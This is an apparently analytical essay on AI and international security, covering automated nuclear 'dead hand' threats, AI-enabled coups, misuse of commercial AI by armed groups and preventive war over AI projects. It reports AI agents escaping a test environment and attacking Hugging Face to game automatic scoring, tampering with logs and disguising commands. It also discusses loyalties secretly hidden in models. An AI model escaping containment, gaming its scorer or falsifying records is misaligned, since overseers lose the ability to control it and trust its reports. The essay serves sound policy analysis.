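A secret "dead hand", as such systems are often called, can still affect the leaders who own it. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* argues that Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait out a possible attack, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. A government that can wait is less likely to launch because of a false alarm. This is the best argument for a dead hand, but the Soviet case supports it only weakly. According to Blair's 2014 account, Soviet leaders also adopted a policy of launching on warning of an attack, so they don't seem to have been very willing to wait.

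### The British experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes an aggressor's nuclear threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

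In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, he announced that an AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second, the AI was also switched on.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. First, they gave each of 800 members of the public one version at random. They repeated this with about 1,060 others, but removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Finally, they gave 117 members of parliament both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

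| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
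| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Even in the first sample, between 42 and 47 per cent of people supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. The automated threat didn't significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, although the researchers had expected it to. Automating a threat might therefore do an aggressor less political harm than predicted.

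*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later summary by the same authors, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects. Respondents in the second sample found the threat more credible, but their willingness to resist did not change significantly. The MPs were less willing to resist but did not find the threat more credible.

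That is a problem for the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their risk estimates for the machine and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The first explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty for its own sake, as many people do, because an MP who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 19 or 59 per cent faces the same average risk as one who is sure it is 39 per cent.

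The first sample is puzzling too. On average, people thought automation raised the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of accidental use by slightly more if it didn't. Since *p* and *a* in the formula above rose by about the same amount, giving in reduced the estimated risk by no more under automation than under Putin's control. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the automated system off once NATO gave in, or they may have found it more frightening. In the study, people's views of how credible the threat was did help explain their willingness to resist.

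The wording may also have contributed. Putin's basic threat covered attacks on his forces in Estonia, but the AI would react to any deployment of strike aircraft that it detected. Some respondents may have feared this wider trigger more than the AI itself.

A survey also leaves out much of a real crisis. The MPs had no constituents in danger and could not consult allies or negotiate with Moscow. In reality, the prime minister and other NATO governments would have made the decision. The experiment is useful evidence that people react differently to the two threats, but the 9-point difference is a poor estimate of how often a government would give in.

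### Defending a country and seizing another

Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system. It would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, when few people would have doubted that the survivors wanted to retaliate, and its purpose was to make sure they could. In the Estonia scenario, Russia can already launch, but it needs to use the machine to convince NATO that it would do so over a conquest.

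The second task is harder. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change, but India fought back. Prospect theory also suggests that the victim of an invasion may be more determined than the invader expects.

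An aggressor's machine is also more likely to fire by mistake. A machine built to retaliate for a nuclear attack can be triggered by nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership, a combination that is rare and hard to mistake for anything else. But a machine that protects captured territory has to detect missiles and aircraft during a conventional war, when both are common. A government can call either machine defensive, since an invader may claim the captured territory as its own.

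### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States build an AI that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with at most six minutes to decide how to respond. They also considered three other remedies: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, and placing missiles near rivals so that those rivals faced the same time pressure.

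Five years later, they explained in War on the Rocks how this might work. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the AI would remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, which avoids the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove* of keeping an automatic system secret.

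They would also reduce errors by having several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, and by bringing in a person whenever the algorithms disagreed. As with satellites and radars, this helps only if the algorithms make different mistakes. It also brings back the time problem. If three algorithms each independently recognise a real attack 95 per cent of the time, all three recognise it only 86 per cent of the time, so in about one attack in seven a person would still have to decide within minutes whether it was real.

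In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) rejects both the claim that new Russian weapons leave American leaders too little time to respond and the proposal to automate the response. He argues that Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska, and cruise missiles launched from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. He also expects an adversary to feed American sensors false data before a war and to destroy many of them once it starts.

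O'Brien would rather give leaders more time and protect their ability to retaliate, with mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and submarines carrying sealed orders in case the government is destroyed. These measures look better than automation for a country with many submarines at sea. Lowther and McGiffin are right that a president who has never rehearsed the decision may make it badly, but their manual mode and regular exercises would address that without giving the AI authority to launch.

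The automatic mode would also face legal obstacles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The case for a dead hand is stronger for a state that could lose its few missiles and all its leaders in one attack, but such a state is also likely to have less money to make the machine safe.

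### When the machine may be a bluff

The respondents in Britain knew that the machine was on because the survey told them so. A real rival would have to work it out. Suppose B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that A's machine exists and is switched on. It believes that the machine would launch with a probability of 90 per cent if B resisted, and that A's president would launch with a probability of 1 per cent. B's estimate of the total risk is then

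0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent, ten times the risk without A's claim. If the machine never fired by mistake, that would be enough to make B give in under the earlier formula, where the threshold was 5 per cent. A claim that B mostly disbelieves could therefore still work.

But A can easily make a false claim, so B should expect every aggressor to make one. B may also expect that giving in to one such claim will soon bring another, which makes giving in less attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that A could make its claim more convincing with a test, a public commitment or a private message. A test can show that the machine is able to launch, but not that A's president has no way to stop it, and any sensible president would want a way to stop it. Unlike a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window, B can't see whether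 A's software contains an override.

An automated threat also needs a definite trigger, which gives the opponent a way around it. Putin's hypothetical threat covered missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could have sent ground troops instead. If Russia made the trigger vaguer or wider to prevent this, the machine would be more likely to launch in response to something harmless.

### When both sides automate

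Automating a nuclear threat is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which works only if the other driver can still steer. Suppose A announces that its AI will launch if B's warships enter the strait, and B announces that its AI will launch if A tries to keep them out. Each government expected the other to give in, but now neither can do so without stopping its own AI.

Suppose two states, A and B, are in a dispute. Each gains 50 if it gets its way, loses 50 if it gives in and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war. If neither commits, each gets 0. If *q* is the chance that B has already committed, A's expected payoff is 50 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000 × *q* if it commits and −50 × *q* if it holds back. Committing is better for A only if *q* is below 5 per cent, even if both machines work perfectly.

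Competition makes a low *q* less likely. SIPRI warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt a destabilising posture such as launch on warning. Two machines built only to retaliate could coexist as long as nothing triggered either one, but two that enforce rival claims to the same strait could not, because their demands would conflict. If B has switched its machine on but is waiting to announce it, A may estimate *q* as close to zero and commit itself too.

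## What if the AI serves a usurper or an intruder?

A government could lose control of its AI if a general used it to seize power, ministers relied on it until nobody could say who governed, or foreign intruders stole or misused it. The AI might also act without anyone's orders, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) did when they attacked another company in July 2026. In any of these cases, State B, across the strait, would see only the results and have to guess who was behind them.

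### Ruling without soldiers and officials

A dictator needs soldiers to guard the palace and officials to collect the taxes that pay the soldiers, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this need for cooperation has limited how much power a small group can seize, and that AI could remove that need by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

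A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey nobody else. An employee of an AI company could hide a loyalty in a model, so that it works normally for its buyers until the employee needs it. If that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to do the work of thousands of planners, hackers and weapons designers. This last route would require one group to get far ahead of everyone else, so its likelihood depends on how suddenly AI improves, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

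Suppose a general in state A needs all of 20 army units to obey for a coup to succeed, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, only five units could refuse, and the chance that all obey rises to about 59 per cent.

Real officers, however, watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), describes a coup as a coordination game in which officers try to end up on the side they expect to win. One public refusal or one confident radio broadcast can decide the outcome. AI units that obey from the first minute could convince the human officers that the general will win, so a usurper might need to replace much less of the army than the arithmetic implies.

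In a small real example from Mali, software took over work that people could have refused to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, who built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. A clerk or judge handling the warrant request could have objected. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local models and doesn't need Claude.

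This was not a coup, and Mali's security services were already detaining opponents. The case shows that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for surveillance, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could replace the soldiers who make the arrests.

### Why a coup might fail

Until a state has large numbers of armed robots, a plotter will still need armed people to surround a parliament. But past plotters have often taken a capital with a small part of the army, and AI could help a plotter choose reliable officers and watch the others.

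A plotter's opponents may have good AI too. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies, so a conspirator inside one of them would have to worry about the other seven. This offers real protection as long as the companies' AI systems stay close in capability. It offers much less protection against a president, who could legally command all eight systems.

The AI might also refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building tools to spy on people in Iran, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the purpose was less obvious. A competent plotter would tell the AI that the opposition was staging a coup and that it had to stop them. Soldiers believe such lies too, but they can phone their families to find out what is happening.

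A different objection, from a commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, is that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily keep it under human control, so an AI with aims of its own could take the power for itself. This is a good reason not to attempt a coup, but it will deter only plotters who doubt the AI.

The most plausible usurper is a leader already in office, who has lawful authority over the army, can buy AI systems openly, and can replace people with them a few at a time in the name of efficiency. By contrast, an engineer who hides a secret loyalty in an AI system has to get it past every test and then keep quiet for years.

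### From one-person rule to war

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictatorships by whether anyone could remove the leader. Personalist leaders, whose colleagues are too weak to remove them, started military conflicts more often than the leaders of civilian party regimes, which were no more belligerent than democracies. Weeks explains this partly by accountability, because a party committee can punish a leader for a failed war, and partly by selection, because people who fight their way to sole power tend to be readier to use force.

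AI could turn a party regime into a personalist one without any change to its constitution. A party committee can dismiss a leader only if the soldiers will obey the committee. Once A's soldiers are machines that obey only the leader, the committee loses that power, and A becomes more dangerous to its neighbour B.

If selection explains most of Weeks's finding, the danger is smaller, because a cautious leader who automates the army may remain cautious. But her cases may also understate the danger. Caitlin Talmadge shows in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and restrict training, which makes their armies worse at fighting other countries. A ruler with an obedient AI army would not have to weaken it to prevent a coup.

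During a coup, officers can also keep the plotters from using nuclear weapons. In August 1991 plotters in the Soviet Union held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home for three days and cut him off from his nuclear command equipment. According to later accounts, the heads of the air force, navy and rocket forces agreed not to carry out launch orders from the plotters. If the plotters had controlled an automated system, no such agreement could have restrained them.

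### Letting an AI make political decisions

A government can also hand over authority to an AI voluntarily. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as the minister for public procurement. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a person still holds the legal authority. How much Diella decides in practice depends on how often officials overrule its assessments of bids. Awarding a government contract for road repairs is also very different from making a decision about war.

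A less formal case came much closer to a military confrontation. In spring 2026 American forces received intelligence that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying components for nuclear weapons. Armed troops took off to board it. Minutes before the operation was due to begin, officials seeking further confirmation discovered that the claim about the cargo was false and had come from a generative AI model. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, which relays a CNN report of 18 September, says an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the model, which apparently mixed secret intercepts with material from the internet.

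The human in the loop worked, which Toyo Keizai finds somewhat reassuring, but people had also sent the aircraft because of the same false report. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article whose author worries about this step, when a chatbot's answer moves up the chain of command and is treated as vetted intelligence. The model had no power to order a boarding, but its answer supplied the reason for one.

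Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, overstates the danger, given the known facts. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no war, and no AI was involved in the mistake. The boarding planned in 2026 would have been more provocative, because armed troops would have boarded without China's consent. It would probably have caused a serious crisis and might have caused a war.

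The article that HeadTopics summarises also warns that American agencies may all end up relying on the same few models. Agreement among the agencies would then be little better evidence than one model's answer, just as a radar can't confirm a satellite's warning if both make the same mistakes.

Combining several opinions into one number can mislead too. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether he was in the compound. The article imagines an AI that turns their estimates into a 63.7 per cent probability. Obama could not have told from that figure which advisers doubted the evidence, or why. Slovic and Lin also fear that AI will amplify people's mental blind spots and flood leaders with information in a crisis (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026).

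Gradual delegation would also help a usurper. If A's ministers almost never overrule their AI, anyone who can alter it can change A's policy without holding office, and the ministers may not notice.

### Armed groups and borrowed AI

The cell in northern Yemen that sought Claude's help with missiles used it in place of software engineers, mainly for guidance software. Its members disguised the purpose of the work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon. After the ban, they kept simulation tools that don't rely on Claude.

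It isn't certain who the users were. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) attributes the work to the Houthi movement in its headline, while the Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) says only where the users were, which is the safer description. The military effect was also small, because the Houthis have been firing ballistic missiles at Israel since 2023 without Claude's help. Yemen's neighbours should worry more that a group short of engineers could run three missile programmes at once.

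Anthropic's report also shows how a rival state can benefit from an AI it never bought. A user in China, apparently linked to a military research academy, used Claude to help build software that ranks an enemy's radars, missile sites and command posts for attack. The user later changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In the strait, the AI that gives A its advantage could also be helping B's planners without A or the supplier knowing.

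A team of Russian freelancers went further and designed a swarm of attack drones that could pick its own targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real hardware. The freelancers claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and concluded that they were not a state body. If such a swarm crossed a border, the country it hit would struggle to decide whether Russia had attacked.

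Banning accounts helps only while the user depends on the supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, but it would not control a copy running elsewhere. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), expects a major terrorist incident involving AI to come from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or from a poorly protected closed one. He defines "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

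### Agents that nobody ordered to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in what it believed was a closed environment. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the attack together and published their findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack without any person telling them to. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR's later report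 found that the attack seemed to be mainly about how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators, who had access to the agents' own messages, thus reached a different view of the motive from the first public account, and a foreign government would have had none of those messages.

Some sceptics think people exaggerate such incidents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that software can do terrible damage without it. That is right, and volition hardly matters to a country under attack, which needs to know whether a government ordered the attack.

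The UK's AI Security Institute found smaller cases of the same kind in July. Its test agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent) and caused no known harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out, the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that distinguishes "control incidents", in which an agent breaches its limits without instructions, from attacks that an adversary directs.

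### Telling an accident from an attack

The American guidance is easiest to apply when the investigator has the agent's records. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026, Christopher LaRoche asked how a government would tell an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face from a rival's attack. Hugging Face itself did not know who or what was responsible when it reported the breach to the FBI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

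Identifying who was behind a cyberattack was hard before AI agents existed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the difficulty of quick or exact attribution among the basic features of cyber conflict. But investigators could treat great skill as a sign that a state was involved. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable clue, because criminals and lone activists have used AI to run campaigns that until recently would have needed teams of specialists.

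Suppose someone breaks into B's naval network, and B's analysts start from a 30 per cent chance that A ordered it. They then find that the intrusion was extremely skilful. A's hackers would show such skill 80 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of other intruders could match it, the chance that A is responsible becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. If AI lets 60 per cent of other intruders match it, the chance is only 36 per cent, barely above where the analysts started. The numbers are invented, but analysts who learned their trade before AI agents could easily arrive at the first answer when the second is correct.

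The nationality of the AI is also a poor clue to who is behind an attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, an American product, against about 30 companies and government agencies. Just Security notes that outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign was, partly because Claude had made up data and credentials that it reported stealing. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the group only because the group was using Anthropic's own platform. If the group had used an open-weight model, no company would have been monitoring it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who used a victim's stolen AI account to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the trail led first to the account's owner.

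A could tell B that its agents had escaped, but a guilty government would say the same, so the statement alone should hardly change B's mind. Aggressors will use the excuse if B always accepts it, but an accident may start a war if B never does. The excuse is also harder to believe when governments are openly adopting these tools. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the United States promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for both defending and disrupting networks. If A has a similar strategy, B can't assume that A's agents were only taking a test.

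Records would be better evidence than a denial if they were accurate. At OpenAI, some agents had tampered with logs or disguised the commands they ran, and investigators found disguised commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed. The agents were deceiving an automatic scorer rather than people, but the records were still wrong. A could therefore hand over its files in good faith and still mislead B. Handing them over would also reveal much about A's most secret systems to a rival, which few armed forces would do in the middle of a crisis.

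Most intrusions probably won't lead to war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though he thinks AI will ease their main constraint, a shortage of experts. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that autonomous hacking will intensify competition between states, but that they will keep trying to avoid undue escalation. Governments can usually take weeks to investigate a theft of data. In November 2026, American officials said that no foreign government was behind a series of outages. Senators still demanded to know the cause, but nobody had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

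The known incidents with runaway agents have also been politically easy to handle. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Both countries could ask American companies what had happened. If the agents had broken into a Chinese missile warning centre during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing would have had much less reason to believe their answer.

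B would do best to look at what else A is doing. An intrusion while A's ships are in port and its missile crews are at home doesn't look much like the start of a war. In a crisis, though, the ships would already be at sea. An incident hotline would then help only if the person who answered it knew what had happened, and OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible.

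## Would a rival attack before the stronger AI is ready?

A state that expects its rival to have a much stronger AI next year may consider attacking this year. This would be a preventive attack, so the attacker doesn't have to believe that the rival is about to strike. It is most tempting when leaders expect AI to cause a large, permanent shift in power and think they can stop it without heavy losses. States have bombed nuclear programmes for similar reasons. But they have also decided against it several times, and none of the countries they bombed had nuclear weapons yet.

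### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

War destroys things both sides want, so there is normally a deal both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what could stop sensible governments from finding it.

Suppose control of the strait is worth 100 a year, and each state values a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain now. Permanent control is worth 100 + 90 + 81 and so on, which adds up to 1,000. War reduces each side's payoff by 100, the winner keeps the strait permanently, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to A and 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to B. Any division of the 1,000 that gives A between 500 and 700 is better for both states than war.

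One obstacle is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a secret military AI would have the same difficulty.

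The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have a reason to break the deal. Fearon traces preventive war to this. Suppose that this time B is the one building the stronger AI. When it is ready next year, A's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 20 per cent and stay there. War will then be worth only 100 to A, so B can offer A as little as 10 a year and A will accept. The most B can do to buy peace now is to let A have the whole strait for this one year. To A, waiting is therefore worth at most

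100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190

while war now is worth 500, so A attacks.

Both would do better if B could commit to giving A 55 a year forever. A would get 550 and B 450, more than either can expect from fighting. But once B has its AI, it has no reason to give 55 to a neighbour that would settle for 10. A knows this even if B's leaders are honest and mean well today. A might attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it were sure that B would never invade.

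If B's AI only reduces A's chance of winning to 55 per cent, waiting is worth 100 + 0.9 × 450 = 505 to A, so A doesn't attack. A would do better to attack only if its chance were going to fall below about 54.4 per cent. B could therefore avoid a war by giving away some of its new strength, for example by sharing the AI. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, for the same reason.

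The cost of war matters as much as the size of the shift. Even if A's chance is about to fall to 20 per cent, A does better by waiting if war would cost it more than 500, half the value of the strait. A nuclear war would cost far more than that.

*War as a Commitment Problem* finds that large, rapid shifts in power are common to preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over things that affect later bargaining, such as a strait. Real wars usually have other causes as well. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk war. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

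### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A might not need to fight for the strait if it could wreck B's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this to any rival that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

If B builds such an AI and loses control of it, A is in danger along with everyone else. If B keeps control, it can dominate A. Either way, A has a reason to stop the project. B can foresee this and may decide the attempt isn't worth making. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

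They describe a ladder of actions that A could take:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the AI during training, through hackers or insiders, so that it turns out disappointing.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply by computer.
4. Strike the data centre or its power plant with missiles.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

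B could bury its data centre to try to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in, they add. They also want states to agree not to fortify their projects, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. That is a strong claim, and the closest precedent the paper offers is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak in one respect. Nuclear retaliation responds to a visible attack, but under MAIM the first violent act is a response to research. A rival has to find out about the research,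 decide that it has gone too far, and accept whatever the other side does next.

### Detection, red lines and retaliation

The threat of sabotage deters B only if B expects A to find out. Suppose the two states share the strait equally, which is worth 500 to each. If B builds its AI and A finds out in time, A attacks and B can expect 300. If A doesn't find out, B gets 50 this year and 90 a year after that, or 860 in all. So B gains on average by building if the chance of detection is below about 64 per cent.

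The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make a similar argument, summarised in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* on Political Violence at a Glance. If a country could see a rival's every military investment before it took effect, it could deter the investment and would have no reason to attack. Preventive wars therefore require some uncertainty about who is building what.

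China could probably track an American project to build superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy think tank IAPS expects American security to be too weak to keep Chinese intelligence out. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. But China's leaders could know all about an American project and still not consider it dangerous. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

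It is also hard to say which projects would justify an attack. The same chips can run a chatbot or train an AI that designs weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre's work is civilian or military. He adds that a country might run its data centre in another country, in which case the attacker would have to strike a state that was not involved in the dispute.

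Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want each power to state openly what it would do at each rung, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that ordinary AI services are left alone. These measures would help, but they assume that rivals can agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Without that agreement, A's red line depends on what frightens its leaders, and B can only guess what that is.

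Then B may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may never be sure that anyone attacked. This makes retaliation less likely but weakens deterrence, because B will try again if it blames its own engineers for a failed training run.

A could accept only a small risk of a wider war. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping B's AI. Success would spare A a loss of 310 (500 minus 190). If A would lose 2,000 in a wider war, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of starting one is below 0.5 × 310 ÷ 2,000, or about 8 per cent.

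B has its own ways to discourage an attack. In another Perry World House chapter, Karl Mueller sorts them into three groups: protecting or hiding the project, threatening to punish an attacker, and making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Advocates of MAIM want states to renounce the first. If B protected its project anyway, well enough to resist hackers and saboteurs, a rival could threaten it only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this would be dangerously unstable. This objection is serious because B has good reasons to improve its computer security whatever it thinks of MAIM, if only to keep criminals out.

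*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the approach of great powers threatening to attack each other over AI, and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. These measures don't remove the commitment problem either, but a state that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack over it.

### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash study how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, might create pressure for preventive war. Uncertainty about AGI could raise or lower that pressure, according to a summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Leaders who imagine the worst may feel strong pressure to act, but those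 who can't tell how large or how close the danger is may be unwilling to gamble on a war.

According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper shows that an AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that experts who convince a government that AI will transform the world may also give that government a reason to attack. It would hardly be safer for experts to say nothing, because a government that discovers a rival's lead late would have less time to think.

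Some American analysts already want the government to prepare for the choice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials run an exercise to work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS told an online event that agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*. Such an exercise would fall far short of planning an attack, but Chinese officials can read these proposals too and might conclude that they should hide their projects better.

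### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of the theory, because few things change a country's bargaining power as much as its first bomb. If large shifts in power regularly led to preventive war, most nuclear programmes would have provoked an attack.

| Programme | What its rivals did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The US did not attack, though it alone had the bomb | First Soviet test in August 1949 |
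| China, 1963–64 | The US considered an attack and rejected it | First Chinese test in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | The US planned a strike but negotiated | A freeze, then a first test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria did not retaliate |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and then the US bombed nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and a US base |

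In a preventive attack on 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme until the attack provoked one. The new programme was secret and followed a slower technical route. The raid therefore seems to have delayed Iraq somewhat, but also made it more determined and its work harder to detect. The Iraqi effort ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

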